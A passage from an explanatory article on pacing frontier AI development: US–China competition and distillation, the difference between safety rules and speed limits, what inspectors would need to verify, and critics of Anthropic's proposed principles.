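- **China might pool its computing power when American companies can't.** On the nine-to-one estimate, an American developer with a quarter of the American total would still have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project that used everything. If a rule limited that developer to half its computing power, the two would be almost level.
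- **Export controls might fail.** Scott Alexander has argued that policy on chip exports could move the American advantage anywhere between 30-fold and 1.7-fold, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. At 1.7-fold, the square-root rule gives a speed advantage of only 1.3, which leaves little room to slow down.
- **The United States might accidentally fall behind.** If it were three months behind but 1.9 times as fast, it would catch up in a little over three months. In the accelerating takeoff with k = 0.5, however, better software also speeds up research. Once China's software was more than 3.6 times as good, China would progress faster despite having fewer chips, and the gap would keep growing.

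The newsletter ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers would slow down too if American ones did. It estimates that Chinese developers trail by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if they couldn't follow American companies. Following lets them distil American models, buy specialised training data for much less a few months after American companies do, copy proven techniques, and steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind the leader.

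ChinaTalk's first scenario considers limits on what developers put into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate it. Each further gain in capability requires several times more computing power, so a large cut sets developers back less than it might seem to. A sixteen-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives the US a lead of about 13 months, halving American computing power would shorten that lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

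On the same estimate, cutting to 29% would cause a delay of about six months, almost the whole lead. Parrack's figures imply that an American developer could make this cut and still match its Chinese counterpart's speed. But his figures are for developers of equal capability, and a country that is behind also gains speed by following the leader. A safe cut would therefore have to be smaller than his figures suggest, unless American companies also became harder to copy.

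In the second scenario, American developers keep building new models but test them for longer before release. Chinese developers would then have less to learn from. The rough calculation in the table assumes that Chinese developers stay seven months behind released American models but never fall more than 13.5 months behind unreleased ones.

| Extra months before release | Chinese lag behind the best American AI, released or not | Chinese lag behind the best released American model |
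|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |

Delaying the release of American models by six months would leave the competition for customers unchanged, while a year's delay would nearly eliminate the American lead in the market. Neither delay would slow development inside American laboratories, so ChinaTalk doesn't count delayed release as pacing. Such a delay could prevent misuse by customers, but it offers little protection against a hard takeoff that begins before release.

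mtslive, in *America First*, argues that pacing American developers would probably slow open models in the rest of the world too, for much the same reason. But the evidence on how much Chinese developers owe to American ones is thin. The Institute for Progress's estimate of how much distillation helps them relies partly on a few experiments by DeepSeek. If Chinese developers depend on American models less than it suggests, they would keep going while American companies waited.

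American companies may also be limiting distillation themselves. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If so, China will fall further behind anyway, and delaying releases will set it back less. But the safeguards may not keep working. They hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software can still see its actions and the finished code, which are both useful for training.

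A hard takeoff would be the biggest problem for both analyses, because the estimates of months per doubling come from years of fairly gradual progress. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a country that had capped automated research might lose its lead in weeks, before it could confirm that its rival had no such cap. The United States therefore seems able to slow down for a few months without losing its lead while progress is gradual and export controls hold, but starting a slowdown after a takeoff had begun would be much riskier.

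### Rules that limit speed and rules that check safety

A safety rule requires an AI system to meet a standard, while a speed limit restricts how soon a developer can build or use the next one. Most rules governments had adopted by December 2026 set only safety standards.

| Rule or proposal | What it involves | Legally binding | Limits speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No | No |
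| California's SB 53 | Published safety information, incident reports | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Yes | No |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | A hotline for AI incidents, further talks | No | No |
| Amodei's principles | Tests, evaluators, a waiting period, thresholds | If Congress adopts them | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman's standards | Proof of safeguards before each threshold | Not specified | At each threshold |
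| Casar–Sanders bill | A ban on superintelligence | If Congress passes it | It sets an end point |

A safety check can slow development if somebody has the power to withhold approval. If every developer had to pass a two-month test before each new round of training, no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by taking the time. The White House accord gives nobody the power to withhold approval. Amodei welcomed the accord, but he argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

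The American and Chinese governments announced their hotline after Trump met Xi in September. It limits neither country, but it could help each side learn about accidents in the other's laboratories. That might bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which would make a joint pause easier to sustain.

The waiting period is the clearest speed limit in Amodei's plan. In the earlier takeoff example with k = 0.5, ten doublings take about 20 months. If all research stopped after each doubling, they would take 24 months with a 14-day wait, 38 months with a 60-day wait and 46 months with a 90-day wait. The proposed rule would slow progress less, because developers could keep using their older models for research during the wait. Anthropic's current 14-day wait would therefore do little to slow an accelerating takeoff, though it gives the company's staff time to study a model before relying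 on it.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options and recommends starting with the simplest, a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models).

AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could pass an AI bill, but the White House might resist it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The United States therefore currently has no common rule on the speed of AI development.

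### What inspectors would have to verify

To enforce a limit on computing power, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each developer controls, including rented ones, and what those chips are doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, so counting chips is easier than distinguishing permitted work from prohibited work. An AI agent doing research runs on inference, so a company could comply with a rule that simply allowed inference while automating its research at full speed. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work served outside customers, and that those customers weren't doing the developer's research for it.

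A limit on automated research requires more detailed records. To check Anthropic's 14-day rule, an outsider would need the date training ended, a log of every task that used the new model, and a way to tell capability research from safety research, which is exempt. A project that teaches a model to find its own mistakes could count as either. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish the log.

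The same critic asks how outsiders can know that Anthropic delayed its training run, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement in a share filing would expose it to legal action. But this is evidence only that a delay happened, and the company still decides for itself when it has done enough to resume.

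Evaluators embedded in AI companies can measure how quickly progress is accelerating, but limits on access and publication restrict what outsiders learn. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It also found that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80% of the speedup. According to Tech Trenches, the published version omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it. thezvi writes that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Those secrets may include the research methods that a speed limit is meant to cover.

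Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, wants companies to report to the government how much of their research is done by AI. This would provide a starting point for measuring changes in the speed of progress. Choosing a limit is even harder. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that keeping control of AI requires capping the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

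An international rule would need inspections in China as well. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's June proposal took treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and called for a credible way to show that developers had slowed down. The missile comparison is much more helpful for chips, which inspectors can count, than for algorithms, which a developer can improve without building anything a satellite could photograph.

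### Who would gain from a slowdown

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics doubt his sincerity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't consider Anthropic's June appeal a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings this year have repeatedly coincided with product launches or fundraising, but admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

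A more substantial complaint is that regulation favours companies that are already large. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion when Amodei published his five principles, so it can easily afford tests, evaluators and a 90-day wait. A small company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with much less money. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, accuses Amodei of letting established developers write the rules. He also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce those rules, Freedom Bunker reports.

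Anthropic's lobbying adds to the doubts. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic then said it would revise that part, and Amodei's November essay supports letting states go further than federal law in most areas. The draft was a much weaker check on frontier developers than his essay proposes, so the bill that Anthropic eventually supports will be better evidence of its intentions.

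Other critics think the proposals don't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligence, wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). thezvi supports several of Amodei's principles but worries that companies could game risk reports and that tests may have no consequences. Companies that want to sell more AI and activists who want to ban superintelligence disagree about where the limit belongs, but they agree that voluntary promises are not enough.

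Pacing can also look like a way to contain China. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres. In an essay about 2028, Anthropic says it prefers a future in which America has defended its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules. The company argues that this future would also give it the best chance of engaging successfully with China on safety.

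Export controls may let the United States slow down without an agreement, but they make an agreement harder to reach. A government that sees the United States trying to cut off its supply of chips has good reason to suspect that a shared limit on the pace of AI development is meant to keep it behind. It also has more reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres, because they could learn which of its ways around the controls still work.
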